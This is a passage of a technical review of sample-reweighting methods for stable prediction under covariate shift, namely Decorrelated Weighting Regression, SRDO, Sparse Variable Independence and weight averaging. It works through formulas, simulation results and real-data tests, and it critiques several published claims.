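Density-ratio weights make the training data resemble one known test distribution, so a hospital that doesn't know where its model will be used can't compute them. It could still look for weights that make the choice of therapist independent of the injury. A model fitted to the weighted data would then gain nothing by using the therapist as a proxy for the missing product.

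Two algorithms published in 2020 look for such weights using data from a single training environment, without any test data. Since the analyst does not know which inputs are stable, both try to reduce the dependence among all the inputs. Decorrelated Weighting Regression removes the correlation between each pair of inputs. The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator tries to make all the inputs mutually independent, which is a stronger requirement.

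### Decorrelated Weighting Regression

Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR) is the method that Kuang and colleagues propose in their 2020 paper. It gives each training case $i$ a weight $W_i \ge 0$, computes the covariance of every pair of inputs in the weighted sample, and adds up the squares:

$$L(W) = \sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i} W_i\,x_{ij}x_{ik} - \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i} W_i\,x_{ij}\Big)\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i} W_i\,x_{ik}\Big)\right)^2 .$$

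This loss is zero if no two inputs are correlated in the weighted sample. It treats all pairs alike, so it also penalizes correlations between two stable variables, which do no harm.

Many sets of weights can bring the loss to zero. With ten inputs and 2,000 cases, there are 2,000 weights to choose and only 45 pairs to decorrelate. Some of these solutions put nearly all the weight on a few cases, so DWR also limits how uneven the weights can be. The full problem is to choose weights and coefficients together:

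$$\min_{W\ge 0,\ \beta}\ \sum_{i} W_i\,(y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2$$

subject to

$$L(W) < \lambda_2,\qquad \sum_j|\beta_j| < \lambda_1,\qquad \frac1n\sum_i W_i^2 < \lambda_3,\qquad \Big(\frac1n\sum_i W_i - 1\Big)^2 < \lambda_4 .$$

The limit $\lambda_1$ restricts the coefficients as the lasso does. The limit $\lambda_3$ helps keep the fit precise, because weights that average 1 and have a mean square below $\lambda_3$ leave an effective sample size of at least $n/\lambda_3$. Without $\lambda_4$, setting all weights to zero would be optimal.

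The algorithm starts with all weights at 1 and all coefficients at 0. It improves the weights by gradient descent while holding the coefficients fixed, then improves the coefficients while holding the weights fixed, and repeats until the total loss stops changing. Each round takes time proportional to $np^2$, so doubling the number of inputs, $p$, makes a round take about four times as long.

Weights chosen to remove correlation can leave the least-squares fit unchanged. In the running example, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ are already uncorrelated in training, so equal weights bring $L(W)$ to zero. Choosing the most even weights that minimise $L(W)$ and then fitting weighted least squares therefore gives the ordinary least-squares fit, with its coefficient of 0.8 on the therapist.

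Choosing weights and coefficients together can give an even worse result. The weighted training error falls if the weights favour patients whom the model already predicts well, and these are mostly the patients for whom $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$. Suppose for simplicity that there is no noise, and that patients with agreement get a weight of 1.11 and the others get 0. The inputs are still uncorrelated in the weighted sample, the mean squared weight is only 1.11, and the model $0.5\,S_1 + 0.3\,S_2 + V$ exactly fits every patient with a nonzero weight. At the hospital with the opposite rule, this model's excess error is 3.60, compared with 2.92 for least squares.

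Kuang and colleagues point out that adding higher powers of the inputs to the loss brings each pair of inputs closer to full independence. This would change nothing here because every pair is already independent. The loss would detect the problem only if it included the product $S_1S_2$ as a separate column.

### The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator

Shen and colleagues start from their result that correlated inputs can magnify a small model error. Their Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO) turns the search for weights into a classification problem:

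1. Build an artificial table of the same size as the real one. Fill each cell with a value drawn at random from the same column of the real data. Each column keeps its own distribution, but the relations between columns disappear.
2. Train a classifier to estimate, for any row, the probability that it comes from the artificial table.
3. Give each real row a weight equal to the odds that it is artificial, and divide all the weights by their mean.

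The analyst then fits weighted least squares to the real rows. By Bayes' theorem, the odds from a perfect classifier are a density ratio,

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{artificial}\mid x)}{P(\text{real}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_p)}{p(x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_p)} ,$$

so SRDO is importance weighting with a test distribution that the analyst makes up. In this distribution every input varies as it does in training, but independently of the others.

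The method works in the running example. $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ in about 900 of 1,000 real patients and in about 500 of 1,000 artificial rows. A row where they agree has odds of $500/900 = 0.56$ of being artificial, and a row where they disagree has odds of $500/100 = 5$. These odds are the same weights that corrected for Anna and Ben's selective filing, so the coefficient on $V$ is again zero and the effective sample size is $n/2.8$.

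This requires a classifier that can use the three inputs jointly. $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ have the same means in both tables, so a logistic regression on them gives every row odds of 1. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* implements SRDO with a neural network, which can learn joint patterns if it has enough cases. Xu and colleagues write that SRDO can guarantee independence if its density ratio estimate is accurate, whereas DWR's loss covers only linear correlation.

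Shen and colleagues also adapt SRDO to outcomes with two categories. Near its solution, logistic regression behaves like least squares with a weight of $q(1-q)$ on each case, where $q$ is the predicted probability. SRDO therefore divides the odds by $q(1-q)$, so that the combined weights remove the correlations. For a case with $q = 0.99$, this multiplies the weight by about 100, so Shen and colleagues suggest ignoring cases that a first model predicts accurately and with high confidence.

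### DWR in simulations

Kuang and colleagues tested DWR on simulated data with a known omitted term. Half of the inputs are stable and half are unstable, and all are Gaussian. In the design for which they give the most detail, $V$ is independent of $S$ before selection, while neighbouring stable variables have a mild correlation of about 0.24. The outcome is

$$Y = S\beta_S + S_1S_2S_3 + \varepsilon ,$$

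where the coefficients $\beta_S$ run through $\tfrac13, -\tfrac23, 1, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -1$ and so on. The linear model leaves out the product $S_1S_2S_3$.

The selection rule described earlier then creates the environments. With ten inputs, it makes one unstable variable correlate with $f(S)$, and a negative bias rate $r$ reverses the association. Since the rule depends only on $S$ and $V$, the simulation tests covariate shift alone. Kuang and colleagues trained each method at one bias rate and tested it at rates from $-3$ to $-1$ and from 1 to 3. The results below are for 2,000 training cases, ten inputs and a training rate of 1.7. The columns for $S$ and $V$ show the sum of the absolute errors in the coefficients.

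| Method | Error in coefficients on $S$ | Error in coefficients on $V$ | Average_Error | Stability_Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.887 | 0.332 | 0.514 | 0.090 |
| Lasso | 0.903 | 0.334 | 0.516 | 0.092 |
| Ridge | 0.903 | 0.335 | 0.527 | 0.103 |
| Independently Interpretable Lasso | 0.908 | 0.335 | 0.516 | 0.092 |
| DWR | 0.581 | 0.077 | 0.473 | 0.012 |

DWR lowers the average error by 8% and the Stability_Error by 87%. It removes about three quarters of the error in the coefficients on $V$. Kuang and colleagues also plotted the correlations before and after weighting. The correlations between the inputs disappeared, as intended, and the correlation between the selected unstable variable and the omitted product also fell considerably. The loss does not contain this product, so the second reduction is a lucky result of the simulation, and it does not occur in the running example.

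The lasso and ridge do slightly worse than least squares. In all the settings tested for this design, no penalised method has an average error more than 0.016 above that of least squares. Kuang and colleagues explain that the penalties generally lead to larger coefficients on the selected variable, and that the lasso makes the omission worse by dropping further inputs. In the table, however, the penalties change the error on $V$ by at most 0.003. Kuang and colleagues also required the penalties to be nonzero, so the lasso and ridge could not reduce to least squares.

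The averages combine environments where DWR wins with environments where it loses. For models trained at a rate of 1.7, least squares predicts better at test rates above about 1.3, where $V$ is still a good substitute for the missing product, but DWR predicts much better at rates below about $-1.3$. The association is reversed in half of the tested range, so DWR's average lead overstates its advantage for an analyst who expects reversals to be rare.

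Kuang and colleagues varied the number of cases, the number of inputs and the training rate.

| Cases | Inputs | Training rate | Average_Error, least squares | Average_Error, DWR | Stability_Error, least squares | Stability_Error, DWR | Reduction in the error on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.084 | 0.012 | 67% |
| 4,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.526 | 0.480 | 0.104 | 0.015 | 77% |
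| 2,000 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.486 | 0.476 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.568 | 0.476 | 0.144 | 0.008 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.523 | 0.480 | 0.116 | 0.014 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.532 | 0.490 | 0.138 | 0.073 | 8% |

More data doesn't help least squares, whose average error is slightly higher with 4,000 cases than with 1,000. A stronger association in training increases the error of least squares but barely changes DWR's. At a training rate of 1.5 with ten inputs, DWR lowers the average error by only 0.010, so it helps little when the association is weak.

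With 40 inputs, DWR is much less successful at what it was designed for. Its lead in average error barely changes, at 0.042 compared with 0.043 for 20 inputs, but its Stability_Error rises from 0.014 to 0.073, and it removes only 8% of the error in the coefficients on $V$. It now has to decorrelate 780 pairs of inputs with 2,000 weights. The 8% figure covers all 20 unstable variables, but selection acts on only four of them, so noise in the other 16 coefficients could hide a larger improvement in those four.

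### Strongly correlated stable variables

The stable variables in these simulations are almost uncorrelated, which helps a method that has to remove every correlation. Researchers from the same group later repeated the test under harder conditions. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) kept the omitted product and the selection rule but gave the stable variables a correlation of 0.9 with one another. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* used the same setting with two selected variables per ten inputs instead of one, and added a setting with correlations of 0.7 within $S$ and within $V$. Both papers tuned every method using only data from the training environment.

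The table gives the average error, with the Stability_Error in brackets.

| Source | Correlation within $S$ and within $V$ | Training rate | Cases | Least squares | DWR | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.435 (0.084) | 0.586 (0.043) | 0.601 (0.040) |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 0.428 (0.084) | 0.421 (0.027) | 0.433 (0.035) |
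| *Sample Weight Averaging* | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 0.393 (0.057) | 0.600 (0.054) | 0.405 (0.034) |
| *Sample Weight Averaging* | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.1 | 15,000 | 0.382 (0.045) | 0.391 (0.038) | 0.428 (0.030) |
| *Sample Weight Averaging* | 0.7 and 0.7 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 0.532 (0.158) | 0.519 (0.055) | 0.460 (0.072) |
| *Sample Weight Averaging* | 0.7 and 0.7 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 0.602 (0.217) | 0.682 (0.040) | 0.496 (0.049) |

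In the first row, DWR and SRDO both halve the Stability_Error but raise the average error by more than a third. A low Stability_Error is useful only if the average error is also acceptable. Here, least squares has a lower error in its worst test environment (0.572) than either method has on average, so a hospital would gain nothing from the added stability.

DWR probably did poorly because it breaks up the correlations within $S$. When stable variables have a correlation of 0.9, decorrelating them requires large weights on the rare cases in which they disagree. Yu and colleagues found that DWR's effective sample size could fall to a tenth of the actual one. Their version of DWR also minimises the squared covariances before fitting the regression. If it leaves out Kuang and colleagues' limit on the squared weights, the omission could explain part of the poor result.

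More data helps DWR, but in the fourth row it doesn't beat least squares on average, even with 15,000 cases. SRDO does best where the correlations are moderate and least squares has a large error. In both settings with correlations of 0.7, SRDO reduces the average error by more than 10% and the Stability_Error by more than half.

The lasso and ridge look considerably worse in these tests than in the original ones. With correlations of 0.7, a rate of 2.1 and 1,000 cases, *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* reports an average error of 0.583 for ridge and 0.653 for the lasso, compared with 0.532 for least squares. Least squares is again the best of the three, but the lasso is now 0.121 behind it instead of 0.002. The harm done by the penalties depends heavily on the simulation design, so the small gap in the first simulation does not show that they are nearly harmless in general.

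### SRDO in simulations

Shen and colleagues simulated ten Gaussian inputs in five pairs. The two inputs in a pair have a correlation $\rho$, and different pairs are independent. The outcome is

$$Y = X\bar\beta + b(X) + \varepsilon ,$$

with standard normal noise. All ten coefficients in $\bar\beta$ are nonzero, with sizes from 0.2 to 1, and $b(X)$ is the model error. They trained each method at one value of $\rho$ and tested it at others, which according to their chart ran from $-0.9$ to 0.9. The table gives the average root mean squared error over the test environments, with its standard deviation in brackets.

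| Training correlation | Cases | Least squares | Lasso | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 1.261 (0.101) | 1.263 (0.102) | 1.130 (0.023) |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.484 (0.217) | 1.225 (0.065) |
| 0.9 | 500 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.384 (0.154) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 1.613 (0.263) | 1.600 (0.257) | 1.384 (0.150) |
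| 0.9 | 10,000 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.560 (0.236) | 1.269 (0.093) |

SRDO's advantage grows with the correlation in training. At a test correlation of 0.9, where the test data resemble the training data, all methods perform about equally well. With 500 cases, SRDO has no advantage in average error because the noise from uneven weights cancels the benefit. The elastic net, the Uncorrelated Lasso and the Independently Interpretable Lasso perform much like least squares throughout. Shen and colleagues note that this setup puts the last two at a disadvantage because both variables in every pair matter.

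The model error in this simulation is an odd choice. Shen and colleagues define it as $b(X) = Xv$, where $v$ is the direction of unit length in which the training inputs vary least. For a pair with a correlation of 0.9, this is the difference between the two inputs, so the term is small in training, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. But $Xv$ is a linear function of the inputs, which means that the outcome is

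$$Y = X(\bar\beta + v) + \varepsilon$$

and a linear model fits it perfectly. According to the formula, the model is not misspecified at all.

If $v$ stayed the same in the test environments, least squares would do well in all of them, because its only excess error would come from sampling noise. With 1,000 training cases and a correlation of 0.9, that noise would raise the root mean squared error from 1 to about 1.03 on average and to no more than 1.05 at a test correlation of $-0.9$. The reported figure is 1.476. Given the published description, the expected outcome given the inputs must therefore change at test, for example because $v$ is recalculated from the test inputs. This change, known as concept shift, is consistent with Shen and colleagues' framing, which treats $X\bar\beta$ as the stable part of the outcome and allows $b$ to vary between environments.

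Even with a change at test time, the description doesn't explain SRDO's success. Weights that depend only on the inputs don't change the expected coefficients of a correct linear model, so least squares and SRDO should both centre on $\bar\beta + v$, with SRDO's estimates noisier. SRDO's coefficients should therefore be at least as far from $\bar\beta$ on average as those of least squares. But with 10,000 cases, Shen and colleagues report a smaller average total error in the coefficients for SRDO (2.762) than for least squares (3.168).

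The formula therefore probably doesn't fully describe how they generated the data. If the actual error term was nonlinear, weighting could have helped as they report, and the test could have involved covariate shift. As it stands, the simulation is weak evidence about misspecified models under covariate shift. The later tests by Yu and colleagues and in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* are more informative about SRDO, because their omitted term is a product of three inputs and their selection rule keeps the expected outcome fixed.

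### Air pollution in ten states

Kuang and colleagues applied DWR to measurements from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The outcome was the concentration of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across), and the inputs were temperature, humidity, pressure, wind speed and wind direction. They treated each of ten states as an environment, trained all the methods on State 1 and tested them on all ten.

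DWR did worse than the other methods in states whose weather resembled State 1's and better in states whose weather was very different. Its errors were the most stable across all ten states. The pattern matches the simulations, although Kuang and colleagues compared states only by the average of each input. By that measure, the two hospitals in the running example would be identical.

The tuning constants were chosen by the errors in States 1 to 4, which requires measured PM10 levels from three states besides the training state. DWR's coefficients were therefore fitted on one environment, but the strictness of its decorrelation was set using four. These four states are also among the ten test states, which makes the overall average a little optimistic. The lasso and ridge were tuned the same way, so the comparison between the methods is fair in this respect.

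DWR would be hard to tune with data from State 1 alone. Decorrelation makes predictions worse for new cases from the training distribution, so ordinary cross-validation favours as little of it as possible. In the simulations, Kuang and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for $\lambda_2$, which acts as the weight on the decorrelation loss in their experiments. Both test scores improved as the value rose to 10 and were slightly worse at 100. An analyst could find that optimum with measurements from other environments, but not with held-out cases from the training environment.

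An analyst who has outcomes from four states could also train on all four. Kuang and colleagues did not include this comparison, so their results don't show whether DWR makes better use of the three additional states than adding them to the training data would.

This also may not be covariate shift. Weather affects how dust and smoke spread, but PM10 levels also depend on traffic, industry, farming and fires, which are not among the inputs. If these differ between states, the same weather goes with different PM10 levels, and DWR's assumption that all stable variables are observed does not hold.

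### House prices and advertisements

Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on houses sold in King County, Washington, between May 2014 and May 2015. They predicted the price from 16 inputs, such as the number of bedrooms and the floor area, and grouped the houses into six periods by the year they were built. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1919 and tested on all six periods.

All methods became less accurate for newer houses. SRDO did about as well as the others in the first two periods and much better in the remaining four, and it had the lowest average error. Least squares did worst. The lasso and elastic net were clearly better, so a penalty helped under this shift, unlike in the simulations with an omitted product. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor result of least squares to noisy coefficients caused by collinearity, and a penalty reduces that kind of error.

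They tuned the methods by cross-validation within the first period, so the result does not rely on prices from any other period. SRDO can be tuned this way because it has no constant controlling how strictly it decorrelates the variables, which cross-validation could turn down. Its weights come from the classifier, regardless of how they affect the training error. This is an advantage over DWR for an analyst who has only one environment.

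The data are divided by year of construction, which is also one of the 16 inputs. The training data cover 20 years, so the model has to extrapolate by up to 96 years, a problem that reweighting was not meant to solve. An error of 1,000 dollars per year in the coefficient on this input changes the predicted price of a house from 2015 by about 100,000 dollars relative to one from 1915. Xu and colleagues' definition of covariate shift excludes such cases, because the test data contain values that never occur in training. SRDO's lead may therefore come partly from a better slope on this one input, and it is hard to say how much of the lead would remain without it.

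The second test used advertisements on the Chinese messaging app WeChat from September 2015. The task was to predict whether a user would respond with "Like" or "Dislike" from 56 features, such as age, gender, number of friends and type of phone. Shen and colleagues trained on users in their twenties, again cross-validating within that group, and tested on five age groups, the oldest of which was users over 60. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "Like" a higher score than a randomly chosen "Dislike".

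Age is both an input and the variable that defines the groups, as construction year was for the houses. The effect is probably smaller here, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases within a group, and an error that shifts all the group's scores by the same amount does not change the ranking.

Predictions were generally worse for the older groups. SRDO improved them moderately overall, and most where users differed most from those in training. Shen and colleagues suggest that the features in this dataset are less collinear than those in the housing data, which would leave less for the weights to correct. If the inputs were fully independent, the classifier could not distinguish real rows from artificial ones, the odds would all be close to 1, and SRDO would give nearly the same model as an unweighted fit.

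## What independence weights guarantee and what they cost

Xu and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that if weighting makes all the inputs exactly independent, a linear fit gives every unstable variable a coefficient of zero, even when the true function is not linear. But DWR and SRDO only approximate such weights, and even exact weights can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Later methods try to limit this loss by selecting variables or by averaging several sets of weights.

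### Which variables should remain

Xu and colleagues define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of inputs that gives the same expected outcome as all the inputs together. Under covariate shift, a sufficiently flexible model that uses only this set has the lowest possible squared error in every environment, as long as no new combinations of inputs appear. In the running example, the set consists of $S_1$ and $S_2$.

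The definition concerns only the expected outcome. If Anna's and Ben's patients take equally long to recover on average, but Ben's recovery times vary more, the therapist is outside the set. A hospital can ignore the therapist column if it only wants a low squared error, but it needs the column to know how long its slowest patients will take. The Markov boundary, which is the smallest set that preserves the whole distribution of the outcome, would include the therapist. Xu and colleagues prove that the Markov boundary always contains the minimal stable variable set. They add that finding the boundary usually requires tests of conditional independence, which are particularly difficult.

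### Why unstable variables drop out

Xu and colleagues consider weights $w(x)$ that depend only on the inputs, average 1, and make the inputs mutually independent with mean zero. They prove in four steps that an unstable variable $V$ then gets a coefficient of zero.

1. The weights change how common each combination of inputs is, but not the average outcome for that combination. The function $E[Y\mid X]$ is therefore the same in the weighted data.
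2. Since $V$ is outside the minimal stable variable set, $E[Y\mid X]$ is a function $f$ of the other inputs alone.
3. In the weighted data, $V$ is independent of the other inputs, so its covariance with $f$ is zero, and so is its covariance with $Y$.
4. Since the inputs are uncorrelated in the weighted data, the coefficient on $V$ is its covariance with $Y$ divided by its variance, which is zero.

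The argument does not require $f$ to be linear. In the running example, the exact weights are 5/9 and 5, which removed $V$ in the previous section.

Step 3 requires $V$ to be independent of $S_1$ and $S_2$ taken together, so DWR's pairwise penalty is not enough there. Mutual independence imposes more conditions than pairwise independence, and the difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. For ten inputs that each take the values $+1$ and $-1$, there are 45 pairs to decorrelate, but mutual independence imposes 1,013 conditions, one for each product of two or more inputs.

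The guarantee covers the coefficient on $V$, but the best coefficient on $S$ can still change, as in the earlier example with $S^3$. With only one input, there is nothing to make independent, so the independence weights all equal 1. For a standard Gaussian $S$, the best line has an excess error of 6. If the standard deviation of $S$ doubles, the excess error of that line rises to 708, while the best line for the new environment has an excess error of 384.

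### Causes that get no weight

Xu and colleagues also state a theorem about the variables inside the minimal stable variable set. For each of them, at least one set of independence weights is supposed to give a nonzero coefficient. The outcome $Y = S_1S_2 + \varepsilon$ is a counterexample. Under any independence weights that give the inputs a mean of zero, the coefficient on $S_1$ is

$$\frac{E_w[S_1\cdot S_1S_2]}{E_w[S_1^2]} = \frac{E_w[S_1^2]\,E_w[S_2]}{E_w[S_1^2]} = E_w[S_2] = 0 .$$

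The coefficient on $S_2$ is zero for the same reason, although both variables are true causes. The published proof constructs weights that make the coefficient nonzero without checking that the inputs still have mean zero. For this outcome, the inputs cannot all have mean zero under such weights. The theorem holds if one drops the mean-zero condition and adds an intercept, because weights that give $S_2$ a mean of 0.2 also give $S_1$ a coefficient of 0.2. But an analyst has no particular reason to choose those weights. SRDO keeps each input's own distribution, so if $S_2$ averages zero in training, the coefficient on $S_1$ is zero.

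Xu and colleagues say that their approach may miss relevant variables "in very rare cases". A coefficient of exactly zero requires an exact balance, but balanced inputs are common in designed data, such as trials with two equal arms. A near balance can also cause a relevant variable to be missed. Suppose 55% of the injuries are to the right hand, so $S_2$ averages 0.1. $S_1$ then gets a coefficient of about 0.1, but with 1,000 patients and these weights its standard error is roughly 0.07.

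Sometimes only one of two causes has a coefficient of zero. Suppose that nine in ten patients are right-handed and that patients injure either hand equally often. The coefficient on the injured hand is then 0.8, because $S_1$ averages 0.8, but the coefficient on the writing hand is still zero. An analyst who drops the writing-hand variable can no longer tell whether a patient has injured the hand they write with.

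### Selecting variables and refitting

A weighted linear model leaves out the product $S_1S_2$ even if its coefficient on $V$ is correct, so its excess error in the running example is 1 at every hospital. Xu and colleagues instead use the weighted fit to select variables, then train a flexible model on the selected ones. In the example, this would keep $S_1$ and $S_2$, whose coefficients are 0.5 and 0.3. With enough data, averaging the outcome within each of the four combinations of their values gives the true function, and the excess error is zero at every hospital.

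They tested the approach on 10,000 simulated cases, each with five stable and five unstable inputs. The outcome was a linear function of the stable inputs plus a nonlinear term, either $S_1S_2S_3/4$ or a small random neural network that took the same three inputs. A selection rule like the one in Kuang and colleagues' simulations tied two unstable inputs to the outcome. Each method ranked the ten inputs, and a small neural network then learned to predict the outcome from the top five.

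SRDO and DWR identified the stable inputs better than eight other methods, including least squares, the lasso and random forests. Networks trained on the inputs they selected also had the lowest average error and the most stable errors over ten test environments. All eight of the SRDO rankings that Xu and colleagues list put the five stable inputs first. DWR worked well when the nonlinear term was a product, but it failed to find the right set of inputs when the term was a neural network and the association in training was strong.

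All of SRDO's listed rankings order the inputs by the size of their linear coefficients. $S_3$, with a coefficient of 1, comes first, then the two inputs with coefficients of $\pm 2/3$, then the two with $\pm 1/3$. Every stable input in the simulation has a linear effect, so the experiment does not test causes that act only through a product. Xu and colleagues also had every method select five inputs, the correct number, which an analyst would not know.

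### How accurate the weights must be

With limited data, an algorithm has only estimated weights $\hat w$. Xu and colleagues bound the resulting error in the coefficients. Up to constants, smaller terms and a factor for the confidence level, the bound is

$$\lVert\hat\beta-\beta_w\rVert^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{w_{\max}}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\Lambda}+\frac{B^2C^2}{\Lambda^2}\right) + \frac{M\,\epsilon_w^2}{\Lambda^2} .$$

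Here $\beta_w$ is the vector of coefficients that exact weights would give with unlimited data, $d$ is the number of inputs, $w_{\max}$ is the largest estimated weight, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. $B$ bounds the size of the inputs, and $C$ bounds the error of the linear model. $\epsilon_w^2$ is the mean squared error of the weights, and $M$ is a constant for a given problem. $\Lambda$ equals $\Lambda_w$, the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' weighted covariance matrix, minus an allowance for errors in the weights.

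The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as $n$ grows but increases with the largest weight. The second term shrinks only if the weights become more accurate. Xu and colleagues use this second term to explain how the two algorithms differ. DWR deals only with linear correlation, so its weights may not approach the exact ones even with unlimited data.

The bound applies only if

$$\epsilon_w^2 < \frac{\Lambda_w^2}{E\lVert X\rVert^4} .$$

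In the running example, the right side is 1/9, while equal weights have a mean squared error of 1.78. For $d$ standardised inputs whose variances stay at 1 after weighting, the right side is at most $1/d^2$. The root mean squared error of the weights, which average 1, must therefore be below 0.1 for ten inputs and below 0.02 for fifty. The condition comes from the proof, and a method that doesn't meet it may still work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

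### The price of independence

The weights for independent inputs become more uneven as the original inputs become more dependent. For two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation $\rho$, one can calculate the mean squared weight exactly:

$$E[w^2] = \frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}} .$$

This is 1.14 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.40 at 0.4, and infinite at 0.5. For stronger correlations, a few cases dominate the weighted sample, and the effective sample size becomes a shrinking share of $n$ as $n$ grows. DWR removes only pairwise correlation, so it can use more even weights, but its effective sample size also fell sharply in Yu and colleagues' simulations.

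The loss also grows with the number of inputs. The table gives the effective sample size for exact independence weights if all the inputs are Gaussian and every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

| Inputs | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size for 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 8,800 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2,700 |
| 20 | 13 | 760 |
| 50 | 411 | 24 |

Much of this loss can be unnecessary. The coefficient on $V$ is zero whenever the unstable variables as a group are independent of the stable ones, even if the variables within each group are correlated. Suppose the hospital assigns Anna and Ben by coin toss, but nine in ten patients have injured their writing hand. Least squares already gives the therapist a coefficient of zero. Independence weights would still remove the association between $S_1$ and $S_2$, using the same weights of 5/9 and 5, and reduce the effective sample size to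 $0.36\,n$ for no benefit.

Exact weights exist only if every combination of input values can occur in training. Many datasets violate this assumption by construction, although Xu and colleagues consider it reasonable because real data always contain some uncertainty. If one column records whether a patient is in ward A and another whether the patient is in ward B, no patient has a 1 in both, and no weights can make the two columns independent. Combinations that are possible but rare need large weights, which reduce the effective sample size. If $V$ agreed with $S_1S_2$ in 99% of the training cases instead of 90%, each of the remaining 1% would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about $n/25$.

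Finally, independence weights remove the benefit of $V$ for patients like those in training. In the running example, the excess error for these patients rises from 0.36 to 1. For 1,000 patients with a noise variance of 1, sampling error adds only about 0.02 with the weights and 0.005 without them.

### Sparse Variable Independence

Yu and colleagues designed Sparse Variable Independence (SVI) to avoid decorrelating the stable variables. It alternates between two steps, reweighting and variable selection. The selection step multiplies each input by a random factor between 0 and 1 and learns how large that factor should be, while a penalty limits the number of inputs in use. SVI treats the resulting value $\mu_j$ as the probability that input $j$ is stable. The next reweighting step then minimises DWR's loss with a different emphasis on each pair:

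$$\sum_{j\neq k}\Big((1-\mu_j\mu_k)\operatorname{Cov}_w(X_j,X_k)\Big)^2 .$$

The squared covariance of two inputs counts for only 4% of what it would in DWR if both have a value of 0.9, and for 83% if one has 0.9 and the other 0.1. SVI therefore mostly leaves the correlations among likely stable variables in place. It finally fits ordinary least squares to the selected variables, so the uneven weights affect which variables it selects but not the precision of the final fit.

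The table gives the results for 1,000 training cases at a bias rate of 2.5, with correlations of 0.9 among the stable variables.

| Method | Average error | Standard deviation of errors | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.084 | 0.572 |
| Variable selection without weights | 0.498 | 0.133 | 0.694 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.676 |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.023 | 0.413 |
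| SVI, repeated rounds | 0.356 | 0.020 | 0.415 |

Selection and weighting each increase the average error on their own, but together they reduce it by 18%, with most of the gain coming from the first round. Without weights, selection favours the unstable variables because they improve predictions in training.

For a nonlinear outcome, Yu and colleagues ran a single round of SVI with SRDO's weights. They trained on 25,000 cases at a bias rate of 2.2, with a small neural network as the final model. The average error was 0.498 for the network alone, 0.469 with SRDO and 0.126 with SVI.

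Their theoretical argument for SVI is weaker than these results. They extend Zhao and Yu's theorem about the lasso to outcomes with an omitted term $g(S)$, and conclude that the lasso selects the right variables if the correlations between $S$ and $V$ are weak enough. In the running example these correlations are zero, yet the lasso selects $V$ first. The theorem assumes that $g(S)$ is uncorrelated with "the linear part" of the model. If the linear part includes only the stable variables, the running example is a counterexample. If it also includes $V$, then $V$ can't substitute for the omitted term, and least squares would already give $V$ no weight in large samples.

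SVI with DWR's weights would also fail in the running example. Equal weights already decorrelate every pair, so the selection step would choose $V$ over the two real causes. With accurate SRDO weights, SVI could select the real causes.

Yu and colleagues also tested SVI on the King County house prices, again training on the oldest houses. SVI had lower errors than the other methods in four of the five later periods. In a second test, they predicted whether adults earn more than $50,000 a year, training on white women and testing on nine other combinations of race and sex. The methods performed about equally well on the other groups of women. Every method was less accurate on the groups of men, but SVI's accuracy fell the least. If men and women with the same education and working hours have different chances of a high income, part of this shift is concept shift, which the theory does not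 cover.

### Averaging several sets of weights

Many sets of weights can satisfy the same decorrelation objective, and which one an algorithm finds depends on its random starting point. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* proposes running the algorithm ten times, averaging the ten weights for each case and using the averages in the final fit. The runs can be done in parallel, and the method needs no outcome data beyond what the underlying algorithm uses.

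Averaging several valid solutions doesn't always give another valid solution. For DWR, the paper proves that it does when the weights must also give every input a mean of zero. Each covariance is then a simple weighted sum, so if it is zero for two sets of weights, it is also zero for their average. With ten inputs and more than 56 cases, there are infinitely many such solutions if there are any. For SRDO, the proof covers a restricted class of weighting functions, and very wide neural networks belong to it only approximately.

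The expected squared error of the averaged weights has three parts:

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{K}\,\text{variance} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{covariance between runs} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of runs. If the random errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs reduce the random part to 55% of its size for a single run, and no number of runs can reduce it below 50%. This fits the paper's finding that more than ten runs bring little further improvement. Averaging does not reduce the bias, so if an algorithm consistently overlooks a three-way association, so will the average.

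Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average error in simulations, first with a single set of weights and then with the average of ten sets.

| Correlation within $S$ and within $V$ | Training rate | Cases | Least squares | DWR | SRDO | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
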